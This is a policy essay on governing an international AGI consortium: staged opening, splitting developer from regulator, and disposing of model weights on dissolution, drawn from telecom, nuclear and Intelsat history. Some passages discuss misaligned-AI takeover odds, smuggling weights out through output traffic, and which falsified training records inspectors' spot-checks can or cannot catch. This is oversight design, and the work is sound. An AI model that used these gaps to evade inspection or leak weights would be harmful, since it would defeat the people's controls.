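The authors do not claim that the plan is safe or likely to happen. Eli Lifland, one of them, puts the chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI at 72% if governments attempt Plan A from early 2029, but says he is "very much not confident" in the precise figure. Hamamoto gives the authors' odds that anything like the plan will happen as 3% to 15%, while 80,000 Hours gives 5% to 20%.

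### Who would say yes?

The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A has no procedure for settling disputes between governments. It quotes an episode set in 2031, in which a Chinese company finds a way for models to keep learning while people use them. Chinese regulators think the method is fine, but American regulators want to ban it. The American president and Xi Jinping bargain and threaten until both countries agree to ban it. More generally, states ban whatever is "generally agreed to be unsafe by a majority of nations (weighted by bargaining clout)".

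The critic argues that a treaty is supposed to reduce the range of disputes governments settle by threats, as the World Trade Organization's dispute procedure does. Without such rules, governments would hesitate to sign a deal that let a rival wreck their economy. Nuclear deterrence also relies on clear signals, such as a missile launch detected by radar, while evidence of dangerous AI might be no clearer than the opinions of experts who usually disagree.

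One of the scenario's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to include and would gladly adopt a better procedure if someone proposed one. The author argued that research transparency and the threat to destroy chips would still improve on the present situation, even if governments had to improvise case by case. The critic answered that the lack of structure would discourage governments from signing.

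The reply is a reasonable argument that Plan A is better than no plan, but a consortium that opens in steps also needs somebody to approve each step. The rule about bargaining clout also has the wrong default for this purpose, because it leaves a practice legal until enough powerful states want to ban it, whereas a consortium would keep each step closed until its members approved it.

Zvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* reports a different problem raised by Nate Soares of MIRI, who expects people who work with AIs on alignment to settle on wrong answers and press ahead. This would undermine the condition for the restart, since the AIs under examination would also do much of the research. Soares would prefer a complete halt, but thinks attempting Plan A might produce evidence that persuades leaders to choose one.

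Tom Davidson worries that the chips built under the deal would make any later race faster. The same danger appears in Gan's model of a pause. Thomas Larsen, who led the work on Plan A, accepts that building more data centres is wise only if rapid scaling brings large benefits, inspectors can reliably verify what the chips are doing, and the threat to destroy them is reliable.

### How Europe opened its telephone monopolies

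European governments have dismantled a monopoly in stages before. In most of Western Europe, a state monopoly ran the telephone network and often also decided which equipment customers could connect to it. The European Community, later the European Union, opened these markets over ten years:

- in 1988, terminal equipment, such as telephones and modems;
- in 1990, most services other than ordinary voice calls;
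- in 1994, satellite services;
- in 1996, mobile services, and the use of cable and other alternative networks for services that were already open;
- in 1998, voice calls and the public network itself.

A few countries got more time, and Greece opened its market only at the end of 2000. The sequence began with devices at the edge of the network, where a faulty one affected few people and its owner could unplug it. Voice calls came last because they brought in most of the money that paid for the network.

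Independent regulation started early. From July 1989, the 1988 directive required governments to have equipment approved by a body independent of the companies that sold equipment or services. Otherwise, the monopoly would have decided whether its competitors' telephones were acceptable. For the same reason, an AGI consortium should not judge the safety cases of its future competitors.

The old monopolies kept an advantage after competition became legal, because they still owned the wires to people's homes. From 1998, Deutsche Telekom had to let competitors rent those wires. Until 2001 it charged them more for a line than its own customers paid for telephone service, and the European Commission fined it €12.6 million in 2003. Five years after the market fully opened, it still had well over 90% of German telephone lines.

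The consortium's data centres and strongest models would be the equivalent of those wires. New developers might need to rent computing power from the consortium at a regulated price, and an outside auditor would have to check that it did not charge its own researchers less. Members could also limit how much further the consortium trained its own models while competitors were getting started.

Europe's opening of its telephone markets is a poor guide to timing the opening of AGI development. Governments agreed in 1993 to open voice calls to competition in 1998, and companies used the five years to prepare, which helped customers. If the end of an AGI ban were announced years ahead, the same kind of preparation could start a race. The European timetable also had no safety tests and no plan for reversing the opening, because a bad telephone company could do only limited harm.

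### Spread that nobody approved

Theft, departing staff and independent discovery could open the field before members were ready. The consortium can make stealing the weights over a network very slow by limiting how fast data can leave the building. A two-terabyte model file would take about 63 years to send at 1,000 bytes a second.

That protection weakens as more people use the model. If the consortium sends out a billion 2,000-byte answers a day, two terabytes of ordinary text leave daily, as much as the whole model. A thief could hide pieces of the weights in that traffic. Members should therefore keep the computers that store the weights behind a separate, much narrower connection. Guards would also have to search people for storage devices, as they do in Plan A.

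Researchers who leave the consortium will remember how it trained its models, even though they cannot memorise the weights. Non-compete clauses may keep them from taking that knowledge to a rival laboratory, but only for a while. One reason to start licensing developers before the final stage is that former staff would then have somewhere lawful to work, where inspectors could see what they were building.

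Outsiders may also discover a secret method independently. In 1973, Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, invented a way to encrypt messages with a key that anyone may know. GCHQ kept it secret, but three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found essentially the same method four years later.

Plan A responds by publishing algorithms and controlling chips. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement instead wanted legal limits on sharing new methods, because researchers might publish an algorithm that makes superintelligence possible on modest hardware. Someone on the scenario's side replied that such limits would have some benefits but would make it harder for the public to judge AI risks and safety cases. Whichever side is right about publication, chip controls would offer little protection against an algorithm that efficient.

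The lag of open-weight models roughly shows how quickly AI capabilities spread today. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models were on average about three months behind the best models overall. That estimate relies on benchmarks, which may overstate the ability of models trained to do well on them. A well-enforced ban should lengthen the lag, because outsiders can currently train large models legally and learn from their competitors' products.

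Before every step, members should measure how long models that anyone can download take to catch up with licensed developers, because members can reverse a step only until the new ability has spread. Suppose they watch a licensed developer for a year, and downloadable models catch up with it after three months. If members then find that the ability is too dangerous, they can't reverse the step, because the ability has already been public for nine months.

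### A ladder of four steps

The following ladder puts these points together. Its numbers are illustrative, and members would adjust them as they learned more.

| Step | Entry test | Observation period | Rule for stopping or reversing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Outsiders use the consortium's models | Each use has a safety case; expert teams fail to steal decoy weights; operators can cut off all users within an hour | 12 months | Operators suspend a use after serious harm, and outside evaluators decide whether to restore it |
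| 2. Outside teams train models on secure premises | Examiners have vetted the safety methods; evaluators can stop any training run | 12 months | Evaluators stop an unsafe run and have the model deleted; step 3 waits until new teams succeed |
| 3. Five licensed developers train with up to a tenth of the computation of the consortium's largest run | The expert council finds the treaty's conditions met and members approve; inspectors find 30 of 30 deliberately hidden chip clusters | 24 months | Refusing an inspection suspends a licence; theft of weights or a serious loss of control freezes all licensed training |
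| 4. Any qualified developer may apply, and the limit rises to the consortium's level | Licensees have kept the rules; newcomers can rent computing power on fair terms; the open-weight lag is longer than the next observation period | 12 months after each rise | A serious incident returns the limit to its previous level, and members vote within 90 days on whether to restore it |

Most patients, companies and scientists would benefit from the first step, which should reduce the pressure to rush the others. In step 4, the limit would triple, triple again, and then rise by the remaining 11%. Because the last rise is small, members would gain little by racing ahead of it. The full process would take at least six years from the first step to the last rise.

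Suspensions would take effect automatically, because a government that profits from a licence might block a vote to suspend it. They would depend on events inspectors can confirm, such as a stolen file or a refusal to let them in, so members wouldn't have to wait for experts to agree. Members would vote soon afterwards on whether to resume, because a rival might have provoked the incident to halt a competitor.

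The observation periods can reveal common failures, such as false records or weak security, but they cannot rule out rare disasters. Watching five developers for two years provides only ten developer-years of experience, so members would still need the safety cases and trials that support each licence.

Better algorithms could also loosen the limit on development while members were still watching the effects of step 3. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a fixed limit in effect loosens ninefold over that step's two years, almost the whole increase planned for step 4. Members would have to offset this to keep the limit equally strict throughout step 3, and decide separately before each real increase.

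The ladder does not include model weights because their release could not be undone. Members could decide model by model whether to release weights, starting with old models whose abilities were already widely available. Before releasing the weights of a stronger model, they would need defences that worked against people who had removed its safeguards, including defences against engineered diseases.

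## Could the developer become the regulator?

Once members license outside developers, somebody has to judge the developers' safety cases, test their models and inspect their data centres. The consortium would be the obvious candidate. Its researchers would know more than anyone about how advanced models fail, its laboratory would have the chips and secure rooms for testing, and its inspectors would already be enforcing the ban. A new regulator would need years to build the same capacity, and most of the people it wanted to hire would be working for the consortium.

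A consortium that became the regulator would be licensing its own competitors. Suppose its models earned $200 billion a year and a new developer would take 5% of that business. Granting the licence would cost the consortium $10 billion a year. It might refuse good applicants, or write standards that only its own kind of model could meet. It might also be too lenient with itself, because admitting a serious flaw in its alignment method would mean withdrawing its products.

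Under Forethought's draft treaty, the project would be both developer and regulator from the start. It would build AGI and earn the profits, and it would also approve members' large training runs. The draft does not list these approvals among the major decisions, so the United States, with its majority of the votes, could apparently decide alone who could compete.

### One agency with two jobs

The United States has already tried making one body both developer and regulator. In 1946, Congress gave the government a near-total monopoly on nuclear technology and created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to manage it. Private companies could not use the technology commercially.

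Congress reversed this policy in 1954. According to *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010), it did so mainly to keep America's lead in nuclear technology and show that the technology had peaceful uses, rather than to address an energy shortage. Officials feared that Britain or the Soviet Union would get ahead in civilian nuclear power. Members of a consortium could likewise open AGI development because a rival was catching up, whether or not AGI development had become safer.

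The new law let companies build and run reactors under licence. It made the AEC responsible for making weapons, promoting commercial nuclear power and protecting the public from its hazards. To attract companies, the AEC offered research in its own laboratories, subsidies and free use of government-owned fuel for seven years. By August 1955, five companies or groups of companies had announced plans for nuclear plants.

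The AEC required a company to get a permit before building a reactor and, once it had finished, a licence to load fuel and operate. AEC staff and a panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, reviewed the application, but the AEC's commissioners made the decision. Reactor designs were too new for universal standards, so the AEC would allow construction before it had settled every safety question. An AGI regulator would face similar uncertainty but could not safely copy this solution, because a model, unlike a reactor without fuel, may be dangerous before it is finished.

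In 1956, a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder, an experimental type of reactor, on Lake Erie. The outside experts had reservations about its safety. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), an American think tank, reports that the AEC withheld the experts' report from its oversight committee in Congress and from the governor of Michigan. The AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, attended the groundbreaking while the application was still under review, and the AEC issued a conditional permit. In October 1966, a loose piece of metal blocked coolant and part of the reactor's fuel melted, but the accident did not harm the public.

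AEC officials gave safety some attention, even as promoters of the industry, because they knew a bad accident could set it back by years. But many thought excessive regulation was the greater threat, and Congress was impatient for results. In 1956 it narrowly defeated a bill that would have ordered the AEC to build six pilot plants itself.

The government loosened its monopoly again in 1964, when a new law let companies own nuclear fuel instead of borrowing it. The AEC still ran the plants that enriched uranium. During the 1960s, a growing number of critics argued that the AEC's rules were too weak on radiation, reactor safety, plant location and the environment, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Our History*.

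The AEC had a separate Regulatory Division with its own director, but the same commissioners were in charge of both development and regulation. The Senate Committee on Government Operations' *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974), a report on the bill to divide the agency, shows how unequal the two sides were. In 1969, regulation received $9 million (3.8%) of the $239 million budget for developing and regulating civilian reactors. By 1974 its share had risen to 14%, and it had 1,400 of the AEC's 7,439 staff, but the committee still called the division "weak and undernourished". The committee also cited an internal AEC study that found the safeguards against theft of privately held bomb material "entirely inadequate", partly because they received less priority than reactor safety.

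### What the split changed

By 1974, supporters and critics of nuclear power agreed that separate agencies should promote and regulate it. President Ford signed a law separating the two roles that October, and two new agencies opened in January 1975. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing and safety, while the Energy Research and Development Administration took over the laboratories and weapons work until it became part of the new Department of Energy in 1977 (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025).

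The NRC's commissioners could give all their time to regulation. The Senate committee also wanted the regulator to be able to do its own research. Under the AEC, the safety research office was outside the Regulatory Division, and contractors did the work, mostly in AEC laboratories. The original bill would have left the new regulator dependent on contractors and the development agency's staff. The committee changed the bill to give the regulator its own research staff and access to the development agency's laboratories, and the final law included a research office.

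The Senate Committee on Government Operations also wanted the regulator to license some of the development agency's own demonstration reactors. A similar rule would be important for an AGI consortium. If its laboratory kept building models after the ban ended, it should need the same licences as everyone else.

It is hard to tell how much safer the split made nuclear power. Nearly all the regulator's first staff came from the AEC's Regulatory Division, and funding for regulation had already been rising for years. In March 1979, about half the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted. The accident caused no major release of dangerous radiation, but it led the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to put much more emphasis on training operators, planning for emergencies and preventing small equipment failures from becoming severe accidents.

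A presidential commission under the mathematician John Kemeny investigated the Three Mile Island accident and found that some of the Atomic Energy Commission's promotional attitude still influenced its successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Something similar is likely if a consortium's researchers become inspectors, because people tend to keep their old loyalties and assumptions when they change employers.

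Other critics have complained instead that the NRC is too slow and cautious. The Senate report cited a forecast of 1,000 American reactors by 2000, but only about 100 were operating that year. High construction costs and weak growth in electricity demand explain much of the difference, though many in the industry also blame the NRC. *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation*, by Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, traces five decades of efforts to reform it. One of the latest is a 2025 executive order from President Trump that requires decisions on new reactors within 18 months.

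If an AGI regulator were so cautious that it licensed nobody, the consortium's laboratory would still have a monopoly in practice after its legal monopoly ended. But a firm deadline for decisions could force the regulator to approve a model before it had enough evidence. It would be safer to require the regulator to explain each delay publicly and to let applicants ask outside experts to review the delay.

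### How Intelsat gave up its monopoly

The AEC mainly promoted an industry that others owned. Intelsat, the international satellite organisation, owned the business itself, so its conflict of interest was closer to the one a consortium would have. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, describes how Intelsat's position changed.

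In 1962, Congress set up a private company, COMSAT, to create a worldwide satellite system with other countries. Two years later, the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed the interim agreements that created Intelsat. COMSAT managed the system. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes, and its share could never fall below 50.5%, but the most important decisions needed a further 12.5%, so they required some European support. Members could not set up separate regional systems.

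The other countries accepted these terms because the United States promised to negotiate new ones. Talks began in February 1969, and the definitive agreements took effect four years later. They capped the American vote at 40%, ended COMSAT's management after a transition that lasted until 1979, and gave members a procedure for setting up separate systems.

Under that procedure, Intelsat reviewed its own competitors. A member that planned a separate international system had to consult Intelsat's members, who advised on whether the system was technically compatible and whether it would cause Intelsat significant economic harm. Their advice was not binding, so Intelsat could not use the procedure to ban a rival. An AGI regulator would need binding powers to stop unsafe projects, so the treaty should forbid the regulator to consider whether an applicant would hurt the consortium's income.

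Intelsat faced competition anyway, from domestic satellite systems in the 1970s and from regional ones, such as Eutelsat and Arabsat, in the 1980s. In the 1990s it lost much of its telephone traffic to fibre-optic cables. By then, rich countries no longer had much reason to support an intergovernmental operator, and the end of the Cold War had made Intelsat less useful to American foreign policy.

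Governments privatised Intelsat in 2001 but kept a small intergovernmental body, the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization (ITSO), to supervise the new company's public obligations. The company had to maintain worldwide coverage, keep serving countries that depended on its satellites, and give customers access without discrimination.

ITSO did not run the satellites. Intelsat, the company that did, changed owners several times. It filed for bankruptcy protection in 2020, and a competitor, SES, bought it in 2025. If members sold an AGI laboratory, its supervisor would need power over any later sale. Otherwise, control of the strongest models could pass to an owner the members would not have accepted.

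### Why satellites are only a partial model

MacAskill and Hadshar use Intelsat to show that countries can jointly build a technology of great commercial and strategic importance fairly quickly, though they do not claim that an international AGI project is the right choice. Negotiators took only two years to create the organisation, and its satellites covered every inhabited continent five years later. The United States could have built a system alone, but it gained more influence in developing countries by including others.

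The example also offers some hope that a monopoly can loosen, since the dominant member accepted a smaller vote and its company gave up management. But in 1964 people generally expected America's technical lead to shrink, so American negotiators accepted less influence later in exchange for control early on. Forethought notes that the United States might be less willing to make this trade if its dominance in AI were likely to grow.

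MacAskill and Hadshar identify other differences:

- AGI would probably have much larger economic benefits, which could make allies readier to join but would also make it more important to share the gains.
- It would have greater military value, so the United States might refuse to share the technology widely.
- Governments paid for much of the early satellite research, whereas private companies lead AI development.
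- The United States needs allies more for AI, especially Taiwan's chip factories and the Dutch company ASML's chip-making machines. This gives allies more bargaining power but could slow the negotiations.

Competition would also be more dangerous than it was for Intelsat, because a rival AGI could cause a catastrophe, whereas a rival satellite system could reduce Intelsat's income. Intelsat gave its members free access to its inventions and technical data, but an AGI consortium could not safely share everything it learned. On the online discussion page for *Intelsat as a model for international AGI governance*, a reader argues that a multinational project would find it hard, if not impossible, to stop the technology from spreading, and that this could outweigh the project's benefits.

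Intelsat's privatisation is useful evidence about ownership and bargaining, but not about safety. ITSO supervised a telephone and television service, so it never had to judge whether a new system might escape human control.

### Convert, split or sell?

Members who wanted a regulator could convert the whole consortium into one, split it in two, or sell the laboratory and keep a supervisor. The table gives a workable version of each. In all three versions, the regulator or supervisor would have no right to sell AI.

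| Question | Convert the whole body | Split it | Sell the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the frontier models? | The regulator keeps the old ones under seal; licensed developers hold new ones | A separate development agency, alongside other licensed developers | The privatised company and any licensed competitors |
| Who pays the regulator? | Member states, through a budget fixed several years ahead | All developers, through a compulsory levy that member states collect | Interest on part of the sale price, plus a levy on all developers |
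| May it train models to test others? | Yes, but only small test models, with outside inspectors | Yes, up to a fixed limit, and it may also use the developer's laboratories | Yes, in its own laboratory, so that it does not depend on the company |
| What is the main danger? | The regulator resumes development | The two agencies stay too close | The company becomes too powerful to supervise |

Converting the consortium into a regulator would be the quickest option because its staff, buildings and inspectors could stay where they were. It would remove the worst conflict of interest only if the consortium stopped developing and selling AI. If the consortium kept doing that work and added licensing, it would repeat the AEC's double role with a stronger financial motive.

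A converted regulator would also fall behind. Its old models would become less and less like the ones it had to judge, and its best researchers might leave for companies that were still building. That would give it a plausible reason to ask to train frontier models again. Members could refuse, but they would then have to give it access to applicants' models and pay salaries high enough to keep experts.

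Splitting the consortium into a laboratory and a regulator would preserve a public laboratory without letting it license its rivals. But the same governments would own the laboratory and appoint the regulator's leaders, and they would profit if the regulator protected their investment, so separate staff would not be enough to make the regulator independent. Its leaders should have fixed terms, and the treaty should bar governments from dismissing them over a licensing decision. Governments with little stake in the laboratory should also help choose them.

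The regulator's funding could also make it reluctant to close a developer. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has raised most of its budget from fees on the companies it regulates since the 1990s. A regulator funded entirely by equal fees from 20 AGI developers would lose 5% of its income if it closed one. If it supervised only one developer, it would lose all of its income by closing that company. If member states instead collected a levy and paid the regulator several years in advance, its income would depend much less on any developer's survival.

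Selling the laboratory would end the governments' direct stake in it but create another conflict of interest, because governments might promise weak supervision to raise the sale price. Investors would pay more for a company that nobody could easily stop. If they expected a 20% chance that the supervisor would halt the main model, and thought a halt would destroy half the company's value, they would pay 10% less, or $100 billion less for a company otherwise worth $1 trillion.

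Bostrom's proposal for a privately owned AGI company shows how a supervisor might work. Ordinary rule-making could be too slow if AI advanced very quickly, so he suggests regular meetings with a government task force, officials inside the company or a permanent oversight board. American officials already monitor production at defence contractors in this way. But close contact can make officials sympathetic to the company, and Bostrom notes that defence companies protect their interests through lobbying and "revolving door" hiring between government and industry.

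Members could accept his condition that the host government never seize the company or impose special punitive taxes on it, as long as the supervisor could still halt unsafe training or delete a dangerous model. They should state this exception before the sale, because investors who learned of it afterwards could reasonably claim that the governments had changed the terms.

Splitting the consortium is the best of these choices. It keeps public expertise available to the regulator and does not depend on finding a trustworthy buyer for the world's most powerful laboratory. Conversion could serve as a short emergency measure if members suddenly had to license outsiders. A sale makes more sense once several developers can compete with the laboratory, because an earlier sale would only replace a public monopoly with a private one.

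### How much should a regulator train?

A regulator can examine a frontier model without building one. Its staff can run an applicant's model in a secure data centre, try to break the model's safeguards, and briefly retrain a copy to see how easily someone could remove them.

Inspectors can also check a developer's training records by repeating parts of the work. Suppose the developer divides a training run into 1,000 equal segments and saves a copy of the model after each. If the records for 50 segments are false, and inspectors repeat 60 segments chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is about

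1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 95%.

This would take only about 6% of the computation used in the original run. But if the developer had falsified one segment, the inspectors would have a 6% chance of finding it. The method could catch widespread cheating but would probably miss a single hidden change, such as a loyalty trained into the model in one step. It also requires training to be nearly repeatable, so that inspectors can tell a false record from small differences between machines.

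The regulator would still need to train some models. It could plant known flaws in small ones and check whether its own testers find them, or apply a developer's safety method to a different design. Members could cap these experiments at, for example, 1% of the computation in the largest licensed run and require the regulator to delete the models afterwards. Inspectors from another body should check that it does so.

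Small experiments cannot show whether a method will work on a model larger than any yet built. Only a developer could test a method at that scale, so the regulator should have staff present from the start, full access to the results and the power to stop the run. The regulator would have to use the developer's equipment, as the NRC relied on the development agency's laboratories, but it would not have to rely on the developer's account of what happened.

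Members should separate development from regulation before the first outside developer applies for a licence. The United States split the Atomic Energy Commission 20 years after opening nuclear power to private companies, and by then the commission had lost much of the public's trust. Splitting a consortium would also mean dividing its property, but members could appoint the regulator's leaders, hire its testers and fund its laboratory while exclusivity lasted. The regulator could then practise testing on the consortium's own models.

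## What happens to the consortium's assets if it is dissolved?

If members closed the consortium instead of splitting or selling it, they would have to find new owners for its assets. When international organisations have closed before, their members have managed to divide the buildings and the money. Model weights are harder to dispose of, because a government that hands over a copy can secretly keep another.

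### How international organisations end

An organisation's founding treaty may expire, though Klabbers (2012), in *Dissolution and succession*, notes that most organisations have no fixed term. Members may agree to close the organisation without creating a successor, as Comecon's members did in June 1991. They may replace it, as African governments did in 2002 when they replaced the Organisation of African Unity with the African Union. They may also stop using it, which Schmalenbach (2017), in *International Organizations or Institutions, Succession*, counts as a form of dissolution. Disuse would be the most dangerous ending for a consortium, because nobody would have taken over guarding its model weights.

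Schmalenbach explains that a successor organisation has no legal title to the old organisation's property unless the parties agree on a transfer. The successor can refuse some of the old organisation's work, and it need not hire the staff, whose contracts normally end with the old organisation. After the debts are paid, members share what remains in proportion to their contributions.

Members would also have to decide who would enforce the ban on outsiders. When the League of Nations closed in 1946, South Africa was governing South West Africa, now Namibia, under a League mandate. It refused to put the territory under UN trusteeship. The International Court of Justice advised that the League's supervisory powers had passed to the UN, but South Africa kept control until 1990. Schmalenbach considers the case unique and doubts that it created a general rule. A member of a dissolved consortium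 could likewise argue that nobody had the right to inspect it any more, so the founding treaty should name who would take over inspections.

### What a founding treaty settles

CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) lets member states dissolve the laboratory by agreement at any time and requires it to close if fewer than five members remain. Switzerland, which hosts the headquarters, handles the liquidation unless the member states agree otherwise.

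The convention divides a surplus among members in proportion to what each has paid since joining, and a deficit in proportion to what each currently pays. A country that has supplied 30% of all contributions but now pays 20% of the budget would receive 30% of a surplus but cover 20% of a deficit. A country that left before the dissolution would receive nothing.

These rules suit a laboratory that does no military work and must publish its results, since its members have no secrets to divide. An AGI consortium could not safely adopt all of them. If the United States hosted the headquarters, it would be in charge of disposing of the strongest AI. Automatic closure could also be dangerous, because several members might leave during a crisis, when the others most needed the consortium.

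Forethought's draft treaty, unlike CERN's, has no dissolution clause. It divides profits by investment and makes the organisation the owner of its models. If the organisation were dissolved, the United States could claim that its 52% of the equity entitled it to the models, and the other founders could reply that equity only entitled it to money.

### The League of Nations

The League took 18 months to close, and it had a willing successor. Its last Assembly met in April 1946 and appointed a nine-member Board of Liquidation. From 19 April the League existed only to wind up its affairs, according to the historian Jane Mumby.

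The UN agreed to pay more than 46 million Swiss francs for the League of Nations' fixed assets, including its headquarters in Geneva. The two organisations valued the property at cost. New Zealand's delegation thought this extremely favourable to the UN, according to its report in the Papers Past archive. League members that had joined the UN received their shares as credits in the UN's accounts, and the others received cash.

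The UN General Assembly's *Transfer of the Assets of the League of Nations* (1946) includes the transfer agreement, which listed the land, furniture, library, archives, and obligations about underground pipes and cables. Officials from both sides checked the inventory. Most of the staff whose work the UN took over became UN employees, and many stayed at the same desks. The UN did not want to run the League's pension fund, so the International Labour Organization took it.

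Some governments still owed the League money. *Board of Liquidation*, a note published in 1947, gives the unpaid contributions as 29.5 million francs in August 1946 and 11.1 million the following April, owed by 21 former members. The last three officials finished their work on 25 October 1947.

### The Coal and Steel Community

The European Coal and Steel Community, which placed its members' coal and steel industries under common rules, operated under a treaty with a 50-year term. When the treaty expired on 23 July 2002, the European Community took over the organization's work.

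Governments could plan for the expiry because they knew the date in advance. European leaders backed a fund for coal and steel research in 1997, and the European Commission (2000) expected about €1.6 billion to be available at expiry. Under the EU's *Decision of the Representatives of the Governments of the Member States* (2002), ownership of the money returned to the member states, and the Commission managed it for them from the day after expiry. The Commission had to keep enough in reserve to repay creditors. It invested the rest and spent the income on research, with 27.2% for coal and 72.8% for steel.

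Low interest rates later left the fund earning less than the €111 million a year promised to researchers, according to the Council of the EU (2026). In June 2026, governments decided to commit all the remaining assets within eight years. Eurometal's *Council of the EU publishes overhaul of Research Fund* puts the total at about €800 million. The Council of the EU's *Council Decision on the establishment of the Research Programme* (2026) still describes the Community as "in liquidation", 24 years after its treaty expired.

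Members of an AGI consortium could likewise put their surplus into safety research to avoid arguing over shares. But unlike the League and the Coal and Steel Community, the consortium might also own something that could kill large numbers of people if it went missing.

### The Soviet nuclear complex

The closest precedent for breaking up a dangerous technical project is the collapse of the Soviet Union in December 1991, although the Soviet Union was a state rather than an international organisation. Its collapse left about 29,000 nuclear weapons spread across Russia, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus (Budjeryn, *Non-Proliferation and State Succession*, 2022). The strategic warheads outside Russia numbered 3,429 (National Security Archive, *3429 Soviet Nuclear Warheads Outside Russia at End of USSR in 1991*, 2016).

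The new states had not agreed who owned these weapons. Russia claimed them all, while some Ukrainian politicians insisted that Ukraine owned those on its soil. The claim gave Ukraine something to bargain with, though Budjeryn argues that it was not trying to keep a nuclear deterrent. In January 1994, Ukraine settled with Russia and the United States. It could monitor the weapons' removal and would receive reactor fuel made from some of their uranium, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Lisbon Protocol At a Glance*.

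The last nuclear warheads left Ukraine in 1996. Russia, the United States and Britain had given Ukraine assurances about its security, but Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. Governments asked to give up chips or weights in return for promises will probably remember this.

American money paid for much of the clean-up. Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar sponsored a law that provided $400 million a year to secure and dismantle Soviet weapons. President Bush signed it on 12 December 1991, two weeks before the Soviet Union ended. The US Department of War's *Fact Sheet on WMD Threat Reduction Efforts* credits the cooperation with destroying 2,531 missiles, improving security at 24 nuclear storage sites and moving more than 600 shipments of warheads to safer storage or destruction. In a separate deal that ran until 2013, Russia diluted about 500 tonnes of weapons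 uranium for use in power stations and sold it to the United States for some $17 billion.

Officials also feared that unpaid scientists would sell their skills to other governments. Russia and Ukraine opened science centres to help employ them, according to NTI (2012), an American security organisation. The US Department of War says that thousands of former biological weapons scientists worked on public-health projects through the wider programme, but that figure doesn't measure how many would otherwise have worked for a hostile government. Russia cooperated on the centres' governing board only until 2014.

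The clean-up also took years to reach some of the material. The National Security Archive reports that more than half a tonne of highly enriched uranium, left over from an abandoned submarine project, remained at a plant in Kazakhstan until a team secured it in 1994.

### Why members cannot divide a model

CERN's formula, which divides any surplus in proportion to members' contributions, works for money because each member's share leaves less for the others. If the consortium closed with $100 billion after debts, a member that had supplied 5% of the contributions would get $5 billion. The formula would not work for a model, because part of the file would not run and a full copy would give that member everything the largest investor had. If each of nine founders took a copy, nine separate parties would hold the world's strongest AI.

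Members can divide the income from a model, or the computing time spent running it, but only if one body keeps the weights. The Soviet warheads in Ukraine were easier to deal with in this respect, because Ukraine could not keep a copy of a warhead it had sent to Russia.

Members could do four things with the weights.

| Option | What members keep | Main danger | What inspectors can verify |
|---|---|---|---|
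| Destruction | Nothing, unless someone rebuilds the model | Whoever hid a copy is the only one with the model | That known copies are gone |
| Sealed custody | The ability to restore the model by agreement | Theft, or a group of members breaking the seal | Seals, access records and the custodian's security |
| Transfer to a successor | A working model | Misuse by the successor, or a copy left behind | The successor's copy and its security |
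| Release | Access for everyone | Misuse that nobody can reverse | That the published file is the real model |

### Can anyone prove that a model is gone?

Inspectors can confirm that a drive holds the real model by checking the file's digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from its contents. They can then watch a machine shred the drive, but they can't prove that no other copy exists.

Their confidence would depend on the model's history. A list of every drive that had held the weights would be fairly credible if the weights had never left two guarded buildings with slow, monitored connections, but much less credible if the model had served customers from data centres in nine countries. Members should therefore start keeping this list when training begins.

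Encrypting the model's weights would make their destruction easier to trust. If the consortium stores only encrypted weights and every founder destroys its part of the divided key, all the encrypted copies become useless, including any that a thief has hidden. Restoring the model would take six founders who had each secretly kept their part. Destroying the key does not help if someone copied the decrypted weights while the model was running.

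Destroying a model also only delays its return if the research records survive. If better methods keep cutting the computation needed by two-thirds each year, a model that cost $10 billion to train would cost about $41 million five years later, even if chips got no cheaper. Members who wanted to prevent anyone from rebuilding the model would also have to control the methods and the chips.

Sealed custody keeps the model available in case a rival's AI threatens the members or investigators need to examine an old accident. Suppose thieves have a 5% chance each year of breaking into any one founder's vault, and the break-ins are independent. If all nine founders hold full copies, the chance of at least one theft in a year is 37%. If each founder instead holds one part of a key that takes six parts to use, the chance that thieves get enough parts in a year is about one in a million.

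However, thieves could accumulate stolen parts over time, and the chance that they collect six would rise to 59% over 20 years. Founders can keep the 20-year risk at about 0.002% by replacing all nine parts every year so that the old ones no longer work.

A sensible plan would vary by model. Members could transfer the models people rely on to a licensed successor and seal the strongest ones with a key split among several holders. They could destroy spare copies, along with models that are too dangerous to keep and that no one will need again. As in a staged opening, they should release only old models whose abilities have already spread.

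### Everything else

The other assets are easier to divide, but several could still help someone restart forbidden work.

| Asset | What members could do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Sell them for permitted uses and share the money | Buyers can switch them back to training |
| Data centres | Sell them to the host country at an independent valuation | The host already has possession, so it can hold out for a low price |
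| Research records | Publish safety methods and seal dangerous ones with the regulator | Copies are easy to make and hide |
| Patents | License them to everyone, or sell them and share the money | The most dangerous methods will be secrets, since a patent requires publication |
| Staff | Offer them jobs at the successor or paid safety research | Nobody can take back what they know |
| Liabilities | Set money aside before sharing any surplus | Some harm may appear years later |
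| Deployed systems | Have the successor run them until users can switch | They need weights, chips and engineers together |

Selling the chips for ordinary computing would resemble the uranium deal but offer weaker protection. Turning diluted uranium back into bomb material requires an enrichment plant, but a buyer could return the chips to AI training by loading different software. Inspectors would therefore have to keep track of the chips after the sale.

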